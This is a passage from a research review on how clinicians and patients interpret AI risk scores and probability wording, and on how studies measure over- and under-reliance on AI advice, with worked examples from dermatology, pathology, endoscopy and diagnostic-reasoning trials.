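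Clinicians and patients can misread rankings in a similar way. *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool* describes software that puts a red icon, meaning "very high risk", beside patients in the top 5% for predicted risk of delirium, a sudden state of confusion. If 2% of patients in a hospital developed delirium, three in five red icons would be beside patients who never did, even if the software ranked everyone perfectly.

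A prediction also differs from a treatment recommendation. A high risk of death doesn't show that an operation would lower that risk, and the patients at highest risk may be too frail to benefit. One doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* trusted such a tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses. Mingels and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, describe the misuse of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed treatment. Researchers applied it to decisions about initial treatment, and the resulting recommendations were inadequate. Patients may also treat a prediction as a recommendation. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* warns that people defer to scores that look mathematically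 precise, and may accept extra monitoring or earlier intervention "just in case".

Finally, readers of feature importance charts may mistake a factor that raises a score for a cause of the illness. A model might raise a patient's sepsis score because a doctor has ordered a lactate blood test, which doctors often do when they already suspect sepsis. Cancelling the test would lower the score without making the patient any less ill.

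### Counts, percentages and pictures

*Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of how to explain fracture risk, states that "X out of 100 people like you" is consistently easier to understand than a percentage. The broadest review of the evidence, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), is less favourable to counts. It examined 99 articles on how lay readers handle single probabilities. One strong study found percentages easier to identify than rates such as "12 in 1,000", while other studies found no difference or contradicted each other. Both reviews could be right if counts help mainly when readers have to combine several probabilities, as in the sepsis example, rather than read just one.

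Ancker and colleagues judged most of the evidence weak, with a few exceptions. People calculate more accurately from bar charts labelled with numbers than from bars or numbers alone. They also do better when rates share a denominator, as in "2 in 100 against 14 in 100" rather than "1 in 50 against 1 in 7".

Icon arrays show a probability as a grid of symbols, some of them coloured in. People remember the numbers better when the symbols are human figures than when they are blocks. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, an online randomised survey, an array of 100 human figures was the most popular graphic and the one participants most often read correctly. Ancker, Benda and colleagues report in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that a risk's apparent size changes when an array shows only the affected people,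 or when the risk is written as "1 in X".

These studies covered health statistics in general, and there is much less evidence on AI outputs. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clinicians often confused the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", even after the interviewer had defined them. They did better with a violin plot, a shape that shows the predicted probability by its position and the uncertainty of the prediction by its spread. One clinician correctly read a wide shape between 20% and 40% to mean that the prediction for social phobia was uncertain.

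### Words such as "likely"

Words for probability are easy to misread. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reports a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those told that a side effect was "common" put its probability at 34.2% on average, while those given the equivalent number put it at 8.1%. For "rare", the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%. A patient who overestimates the risk of side effects this much could refuse a drug for no good reason. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports that people estimated risks more accurately from words and numbers together than from words alone.

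People also differ in how they interpret words for probability. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. They read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. A patient may therefore read "possible cancer" as more likely than "possible cold sore" when the writer meant the same probability.

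A language model's wording also may not reflect how often it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 US adults to judge whether answers to exam and trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were correct. Participants, who saw only the text, generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions, and they were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC about 0.6). The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, distinguished right from wrong answers better (AUC 0.75 to 0.78). Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting errors.

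Participants responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the answers whose wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' confidence in those answers came closer to the model's actual accuracy. But participants didn't answer the exam questions more accurately themselves, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to improve on a doubtful answer.

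*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how people understand expressions of confidence with how well those expressions predict a correct answer from a model. People take "very likely" to mean about 85% and "I think" to mean about 63%. For GPT-4o on science questions, the order was reversed, with fitted values of 0.36 for "very likely" and 0.71 for "I think". The exact values deserve caution because they rest on a few hundred training questions, and the lowest and highest phrases came out at exactly 0 and 1, which suggests that the scale was stretched to fit. Stretching wouldn't reverse the order, though, so a reader who trusted "very likely" more than "I think" would have been misled.

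The human meanings still helped to predict which answers were correct in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on medical exam questions, they worked about as well as two standard technical methods. On the science questions, values fitted to one model also largely worked for other models, although no single set fits them all because the models differ. All these models are older than those in use in December 2026, and neither study tested patients or clinicians reading advice about real care.

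### What clinicians want from performance information

Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024 about what information should accompany clinical AI. Above all, the clinicians wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered and which groups, such as pregnant women, the developers had left out.

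Clinicians found the AUC hard to use. One said a model with an AUC of 0.88 still isn't good if the balance between sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the clinical question. Another could work out what such figures meant but couldn't immediately say whether they were good. Clinicians preferred to see sensitivity, specificity and the number of false alarms at the threshold where they would act, and they wanted to know when a result was "good enough" to support a treatment decision. The AI experts also wanted to show the uncertainty around each prediction so clinicians could recognise unusual cases.

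AI experts thought it safest for the software to block predictions when a patient was unsuitable for the tool, or at least to show a warning. Some clinicians objected that they could judge suitability themselves, since a patient's age in years may be a poor guide to their fitness. Others expected colleagues to ignore another pop-up.

Participants also compared three existing formats for describing a model. They preferred the first page of Model Facts, a short summary inspired by the fact boxes that explain a drug's benefits and risks. But it lacked some details about the training data that they found in TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for research papers. They suggested putting a brief summary in the clinical software, with more detail available on request.

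In these interviews, clinicians said what they wanted, which may differ from what they would understand. Mingels and colleagues cite an earlier study by Frey and colleagues in which readers did not understand the performance table in Model Facts. The clinicians interviewed all worked in academic medical centres or a specialised institute, and many seemed to know little about AI. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that studies of clinicians have mostly measured their willingness to use AI and have seldom tested whether they can interpret its validation figures. A simple test would be to show clinicians the sensitivity and specificity of an alert used on their own ward, along with the base rate of the illness there, and ask how many of the next 100 flagged patients will be ill.

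## Measuring over-reliance from the decisions people make

A doctor can answer every question about an AI output correctly and still follow that output when it is wrong. To find out how often this happens, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong and record what they decide. They either compare groups that receive different advice or compare each person's answers before and after the advice.

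### Comparing groups

In a group comparison, researchers randomly assign participants to receive correct advice, wrong advice or no advice. The wrong advice usually contains seeded errors, which the researchers insert on purpose. Qazi and colleagues used flawed suggestions from a language model in a randomised trial with physicians.

Suppose 300 doctors are randomly split into three groups of 100 to diagnose the same patient. Without advice, 70 doctors get the diagnosis right. With correct advice 85 do, and with advice that contains a deliberate error only 55 do. Because the groups were random, the error is the likely cause of the drop from 70 to 55. Blaming the AI for all 45 wrong answers in the last group would overstate the harm, since about 30 of those doctors would have been wrong anyway. The group without advice is also needed to separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of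 bad advice, because the gap of 30 between the other two groups combines them.

The drop of 15 is also a net figure. The error may have misled 15 doctors, or it may have misled 20 and prompted five others to look again and correct a mistake of their own. The group totals would be the same in both cases, and they don't show which doctors were misled.

This design lets doctors see the advice alongside the case from the start, as they would with many clinical systems. Seeding errors also gives researchers enough mistakes to study, since accurate software makes few of its own. But invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and participants who see many of them may become unusually suspicious.

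### Comparing answers before and after advice

In a before-and-after study, participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this design. The design shows who changed their answer and whether the change was for the better.

However, answering before seeing the AI's advice changes the task. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that people who have already worked through a case may react differently to advice and may cling to their first answer. Some people would also change their minds on a second look without any advice. To measure how often this happens, a study needs a control group that answers twice without seeing the AI's advice.

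Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw an algorithm's prediction with the case, while others made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the people who answered first relied on the algorithm closer to the ideal amount, but were slightly worse at choosing which predictions to follow. A before-and-after study may therefore make reliance look more appropriate than it would be in a clinic where the advice is on the screen from the start.

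### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues use the first answer to define two rates. They count only cases in which either the person or the AI was right at the start, but not both:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
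| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of correct advice that people accept when they were first wrong. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of wrong advice that they resist when they were first right:

RAIR = cases of correct reliance on the AI / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases of correct self-reliance / all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

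Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a perfect decision-maker would score 1 on each. A high score on one rate means little without the score on the other, because someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse.

Experiments on explanations show why both RAIR and RSR should be reported. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR barely changed (71.9% and 69.5%). *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR. Reporting RAIR alone would have made both kinds of explanation look like improvements.

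The two rates leave out cases where the person and the AI were both right or both wrong. But wrong advice can also do harm by confirming a mistake that the person might otherwise have caught. Raees and Papangelis describe an approach by Cabitza and colleagues that also counts these cases and treats a mistake that the AI confirms as "detrimental reliance".

### Forty-six physicians and an assistant that cites its sources

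Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied these measures to physicians who assess skin conditions. They built CORA, an assistant that answers questions by searching guidelines and a dermatology textbook, and shows the passages it used. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, which is older than the models in use in December 2026.

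Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. For each question, a physician:

1. chose an answer alone
2. saw CORA's answer and its sources, and judged whether each source contained enough information to support that answer
3. kept or changed the original answer

The errors were CORA's own rather than deliberately inserted, and the physicians never learned which answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

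The published counts imply this full breakdown:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 | 128 |

The two middle rows give both rates:

RAIR = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

RSR = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

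The physicians accepted nearly two-thirds of the correct advice they needed and resisted nearly two-thirds of the wrong advice that could have misled them. If they had simply deferred to CORA, RSR would have been close to zero.

The table shows that physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times, but only 17 of these changes followed wrong advice. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's correct answer, so over-reliance can't explain the change.

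The study had no control group, so Chanda and colleagues can't rule out that some of the improvement came from reconsidering the question. The bottom row suggests that this effect was small. When CORA was also wrong, none of the 44 wrong answers became right, although a second look alone should have corrected a few. This isn't conclusive, because those questions may have been harder and CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged further thought.

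Whether this counts as appropriate reliance depends on the definition. Chanda and colleagues place the physicians in the "appropriate reliance" part of their chart because both rates are above 50%. Schemmer and colleagues, who devised the measures, set a stricter test, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. People must therefore reject wrong advice in favor of the right answer more often than they reject correct advice. Here physicians did the former 31 times and the latter 61 times. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answers.

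That does not justify copying CORA in a clinic. The study used only questions for which the system rated its evidence as sufficient, which were fewer than half of the original set. The questions also came from written exams rather than from patient care.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

The overall rates hide a large difference between advice that seemed to have support and advice that did not. Chanda and colleagues split the cases by whether the physician had judged that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

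| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR (accepted correct advice) | 93 / 121 = 76.9% | 17 / 50 = 34.0% |
| RSR (resisted wrong advice) | 8 / 23 = 34.8% | 23 / 25 = 92.0% |

Physicians who thought a source supported CORA's advice were more than twice as likely to accept correct advice, but they were also far more likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one. They made 15 of the 17 harmful changes that followed wrong advice.

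Asking for these judgements helps to locate the misreading because it records a step between seeing the advice and acting on it. If CORA's answer is wrong, Chanda and colleagues reason, no source can truly have supported it. A physician who judged a source supportive had therefore taken the passage to establish something that it did not, perhaps because it covered the right disease or drug without settling the question. (This assumes that the exam's answer key is correct and that the sources don't contradict it.)

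The judgements divide the 48 cases of wrong advice into four groups:

- In 15 cases, the physician saw support and gave up the right answer. A misread source may well have caused the error.
- In eight cases, the physician saw support but kept the right answer. The final decision alone would give no sign of a misreading.
- In two cases, the physician saw no support and still gave up the right answer. Something other than the sources must explain this, such as general faith in the AI or doubt about the first answer.
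- In 23 cases, the physician saw no support and kept the right answer.

Each group needs a different response. For example, clearer citations might help the physicians in the 15 cases, but would do little for those in the two cases who changed their answer without believing the citations.

Chanda and colleagues blame the display, which made wrong answers look well founded, rather than the physicians' judgement. But a reader can also misread a misleading display, and a hospital would want to know about both the display's flaws and the reader's mistakes.

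The size of the gap is uncertain because the RSR figures come from only 23 and 25 cases. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% with perceived support and from 79% to 100% without it. The intervals don't overlap, so some difference is likely.

The cause is also uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign perceived support. Physicians judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer. Those it had already persuaded may have read the sources more generously, although they were told to judge them separately from whether the answer was correct. In that case, the change of mind would have caused the judgement of support. Physicians who were unsure of a topic might also have been more likely both to misjudge a source and to change their answer.

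The procedure may have affected the results. Physicians had to judge every source, with the relevant sentences highlighted, whereas a busy doctor might not open the sources at all. The study can't show how a doctor would respond to seeing a citation without opening the source.

A randomised experiment outside medicine makes a causal effect more plausible. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. The researchers made the overall advice right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement carried no information about accuracy. Seeing the conclusions agree still made people more likely to follow the advice, while seeing them disagree had no effect.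 Pricing cars is very different from dermatology, but the experiment shows that a reassuring cue alone can make people more likely to accept both good and bad advice.

To settle the question for citations, Chanda and colleagues propose presenting both correct and incorrect answers with sources that support them, sources that contradict them, sources that only share their topic, or no sources.

### Telling good advice from bad, or just accepting more of it

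Two people can have different acceptance rates because one is better at judging advice or because one is more willing to take it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these explanations. It uses two rates:

- H, the hit rate, is the share of right advice that people accept.
- F, the false alarm rate, is the share of wrong advice that people accept.

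With the measures above, H equals RAIR and F equals 1 − RSR. The theory then converts each rate to a z-score, its position on a normal curve. A rate of 50% has a z-score of 0, a rate of 84% has a z-score of about 1 and a rate of 16% has one of about −1. The z-scores give two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first measure, d′, rises as people get better at telling right advice from wrong, and it is 0 if they accept both equally often. The second, c, shows their general willingness to accept advice. It is negative if they tend to accept it, positive if they tend to reject it and 0 if they lean neither way.

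An illustrative calculation with the CORA figures gives:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.643 | 0.354 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| At least one source judged supportive | 0.769 | 0.652 | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| No source judged supportive | 0.340 | 0.080 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

For example, d′ with perceived support is z(0.769) − z(0.652) = 0.73 − 0.39 = 0.34.

The physicians leaned towards accepting advice when they saw support and strongly towards rejecting it when they did not, so on average they seem to have leaned neither way. They also seem to have been worse at telling right advice from wrong when they saw support.

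The change in c is better established than the change in d′. Only two of the 25 physicians who perceived no support accepted wrong advice, and if one more had done so, d′ would have fallen from 0.99 to 0.76. Within the confidence intervals for RSR alone, d′ could be as high as 0.80 with perceived support and as low as 0.40 without it, so the true order could be reversed. No values within those intervals would reverse the order of c.

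A more fundamental reason to treat these numbers as illustrative is that H and F come from different kinds of cases. In a typical signal detection experiment, the same observers face signals and noise under the same conditions. Here, H comes from cases where the physician's first answer was wrong, and F from cases where it was right. Physicians who start with the right answer probably know more about that question, which gives them a reason to resist wrong advice even if they can't judge it. The d′ score therefore reflects both this prior knowledge and skill at evaluating CORA's advice.

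*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much a person's starting answer matters. It analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including two on skin cancer and two on finding lesions during colonoscopy. When people disagreed with the AI, they accepted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. A second person, who answered without seeing the AI's advice, chose the right answer over the AI's wrong one only 47% of the time. Much of the apparent skill at rejecting bad advice may therefore come from people who happened to be right and kept their answer.

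Signal detection is still useful for choosing a remedy. In one of the datasets, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, little better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues calculate that these people would have done much better simply by accepting more advice. In another dataset, people judged whether book reviews were positive with 88% accuracy, and the AI with 84%. Accepting more or less advice would have helped these people little, and they needed to become better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

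### Separating two kinds of loss

Signal detection describes how people respond to advice but not what their errors cost. The decision-theoretic measure of Guo and colleagues, introduced earlier, fills this gap by comparing people's results with what a perfectly rational decision-maker could have achieved. It uses four scores:

- The baseline, R₀, is the score from always following whichever of the person or the AI does better on average.
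- The benchmark, R, is the score of a rational decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between them in each case.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The behavioural score, B, is what the real person achieved.

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues express two losses as shares of it, reliance loss (from following the AI too often or too rarely) and discrimination loss (from following it in the wrong cases):

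reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans, and one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 54 of the 60 sharp scans and 12 of the 40 blurred ones. The doctor follows the AI on 50 sharp scans and 20 blurred ones, chosen at random within each type.

| Score | How to reach it | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
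| Baseline, R₀ | Follow the AI on every scan | 66 |
| Benchmark, R | Follow the AI on all 60 sharp scans and no blurred ones | 82 |
| Constrained benchmark, Rᵐ | Follow the AI 70 times, on all 60 sharp scans and 10 blurred ones | 78 |
| Doctor's score, B | Follow the AI on 50 sharp scans and 20 blurred ones | 66 |

The reliance loss is (82 − 78) / 16 = 0.25, and the discrimination loss is (78 − 66) / 16 = 0.75. A quarter of the loss therefore comes from following the AI too often (70 times when 60 would be ideal), and three-quarters comes from following it on the wrong scans. The doctor needs to learn that the AI is less reliable on blurred scans, which a general warning to trust it less would not teach.

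Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Most of people's loss in performance came from misjudging which questions to accept the AI's advice on. They also relied on the AI too much overall, which Bansal and colleagues had suggested was why explanations failed to help, but this lowered their performance very little.

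The reanalysis of Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by overruling it. An experiment like that therefore can't show whether people are good at combining their own judgement with an AI's.

By the standard of Guo and colleagues, the physicians in the CORA study relied on it too little overall, even though the paper's title warns of "false reliance". In 219 decisions, the physician's answer differed from CORA's and one of the two was right. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 (78%), but physicians adopted its answer in only 127 (58%). This count is 127 only if the 17 who gave up a right answer after wrong advice all switched to CORA's.

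Both descriptions are accurate. When physicians saw support for CORA's advice, they sided with it in 75% of these disagreements, and it was right in 84%. When they saw none, they sided with it in 25%, and it was right in 67%. Perceived support did indicate accuracy, but physicians' willingness to follow CORA changed much more than its accuracy did. A campaign against over-reliance might have prevented some of the 17 harmful changes while adding to the 61 cases where physicians rejected correct advice.

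Counting right answers treats every error as equally serious. The framework works with any scoring rule, so a hospital could instead penalize a missed melanoma much more than an unnecessary biopsy. The ideal amount of reliance would then depend on which mistakes the AI tends to make.

The framework is harder to apply than RAIR and RSR because its benchmark requires the probability that the AI is right in each case. Researchers have to estimate this probability for written cases or scans, because no two are alike. If they treat the observed outcomes as if a rational person could have predicted them, the benchmark is too high. If they group similar cases, they lose information and the benchmark is too low. The framework also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, but a doctor who disagrees with an AI may settle on a third diagnosis or order another test.

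### Why people followed the advice

These measures all show that people followed wrong advice, but not why. A physician who drops a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong one from an AI may have misread a cited guideline, deferred to software that is usually right, or clicked "accept" out of tiredness. All three errors have the same effect on RSR, d′ and discrimination loss, although only the first is a misreading.

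Raees and Papangelis recommend that researchers study the causes of inappropriate reliance, including poor self-assessment, bias, limited knowledge of AI and how much is at stake. Recording people's confidence before and after the advice and asking them why they changed an answer would help. Physicians' judgements about CORA's sources are also valuable because they are evidence of what the physicians believed when they made their final decisions.

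A misreading that happens to do no harm may also not show up in the decision, as in the earlier example of the missing flag and the open artery. Many outputs, such as a summary of a hospital stay, don't offer a single answer to accept or reject. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed these measures mostly for tasks with a fixed right answer, and that text from generative AI may need different measures.

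The problem is greater outside experiments. A hospital may know from its acceptance logs that doctors followed 90% of an AI's recommendations, but it can't calculate RAIR or RSR without also knowing the doctors' first answers and the correct diagnoses.

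## How clinicians respond to wrong AI advice

Wrong AI advice makes clinicians less accurate, even when they have been trained to check it. They also reject a lot of correct advice, and in some studies they missed more correct diagnoses by doing this than by following wrong advice.

### Trained physicians and flawed recommendations

Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using ordinary diagnostic resources and, optionally, recommendations from GPT-4o.

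*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a trial that randomly assigned physicians to two equal groups. One group could see an LLM's recommendations unchanged. For the other, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the entry, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

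The score covered reasoning as well as the final answer. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration, lists what earned points in each case:

- up to three plausible diagnoses, for one point each
- the findings that supported or counted against a diagnosis, for one point if partly correct and two if fully correct
- the final diagnosis, for one point if reasonable and two if it was the best answer
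- up to three next steps for investigating the patient, for one or two points each

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

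These averages include the three cases without seeded errors. If the errors did not affect scores in those cases, the reasoning score must have fallen by about 28 points in the three cases with errors. The averages also include physicians who may never have seen an error, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service.

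The course did not prevent over-reliance, but it may have reduced it. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show how untrained physicians would have done. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly flawed advice was worse than none. KAUST's seminar announcement, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), calls the comparison group "unassisted", but both groups had GPT-4o. In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 trained physicians worked with or without GPT-4o. KAUST puts the gain from using it at 27.5 points. Trained physicians can therefore benefit a great deal from a model's advice and still be misled when it is wrong.

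### Overturned judgements in pathology

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to an AI's own mistakes. Its 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Participants first worked without the AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with its estimates on screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

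An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, participants crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 right answers wrong. The AI still reduced the typical error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A tool can therefore make estimates more accurate on average while causing more harmful than helpful changes at the threshold that matters for treatment.

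Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 of 560 assessments. The 560 include many cases in which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong, so 7% is not the share of correct first judgements that wrong advice overturned. If, for example, only 140 assessments had paired a correct first judgement with wrong advice, that share would be 27%. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 26% one week could easily estimate 24% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

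Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 19 times under the time pressure of a countdown and 19 times without it. The resulting errors were larger under pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but this could be chance because the cases were so few and the errors so varied. The evidence is better that people under pressure moved further towards the AI's estimate in general.

The study also measured anchoring, the pull that a number someone has seen exerts on their own judgement. A common measure is the weight of advice:

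weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who moves from 20% to 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 40% has moved halfway towards it, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's, and 0.30 when it was further away. Even a weight of 0.30 would move the pathologist from 20% to 26%, across the treatment threshold.

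This may not be bias, since averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a weight of about 0.5 can be rational. The participants also may not have been as good at telling good advice from bad as they appeared. People whose first estimate was far off would probably have come closer on a second attempt even without advice, which would look like following good advice.

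### When treatment results contradict the AI

In these studies, the clinicians got no evidence afterwards that the AI had been wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which physicians did get that evidence. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In reality, the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

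| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
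| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |

After seeing all 60 results, physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability on average; the second experiment did not include this rating. Neither the reliability ratings nor physicians' general attitudes to AI predicted how often they gave the drug, so a trust questionnaire would not have identified the physicians whom the labels influenced most.

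Later results might correct a single wrong answer, but these physicians kept the false belief even after seeing later results. One reason may be that the labels affected whom the physicians treated, and therefore the results they saw. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, because more of them received the drug. A physician who compared those totals would conclude that the AI was right. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare only treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. In the second experiment, physicians needed to compare treated with untreated patients, but they left only six or seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

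The physicians may also have had good reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong grounds not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that this could explain the prescribing, but argue that ratings made after 60 results should have reflected those results.

The experiments can't show whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI, because no group saw labels from another source. People tend to overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so the AI's labels explain the gap between the two groups' ratings better than they explain the belief that a useless drug worked.

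### Losing accuracy by rejecting good advice

Under-reliance on AI was the larger problem in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025). The study analysed how 22 endoscopists, with and without AI, judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the gullet lining that can lead to cancer. Across the 1,034 decisions in the published counts, the endoscopists were right 69% of the time without AI and 74% with it, while the AI alone was right 85% of the time.

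When using AI, the endoscopists gave a wrong answer despite correct advice in 165 decisions (16%). They abandoned a right answer after wrong advice in only 20 (2%). Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust in the AI would have produced about 16% more correct assessments, but they don't subtract the 55 decisions in which the endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong. The net improvement would have been about 11 percentage points.

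In interviews, endoscopists often could not say why they had ignored the AI, except that it "did not feel right". Some also found parts of the display hard to understand. In 82% of the switches from a wrong answer to a right one, the highlighted area stayed steady on the screen instead of flickering. Some apparent distrust of the AI may therefore have been difficulty reading its output.

Dermatologists rejected even more correct advice in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment by Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025). The 223 participants (a different group from the 223 physicians above) classified skin lesions in 24 sets of images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. The researchers controlled when the advice was wrong.

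| | Correct advice accepted after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | Right first answer kept after wrong advice (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 139 / 1,384 = 10% | 487 / 569 = 86% |
| Roser and colleagues | 86 / 240 = 36% | 50 / 70 = 71% |

After seeing the AI's advice, the dermatologists changed 139 answers from wrong to right and 82 from right to wrong. The net gain of 57 correct answers in more than 5,000 decisions raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

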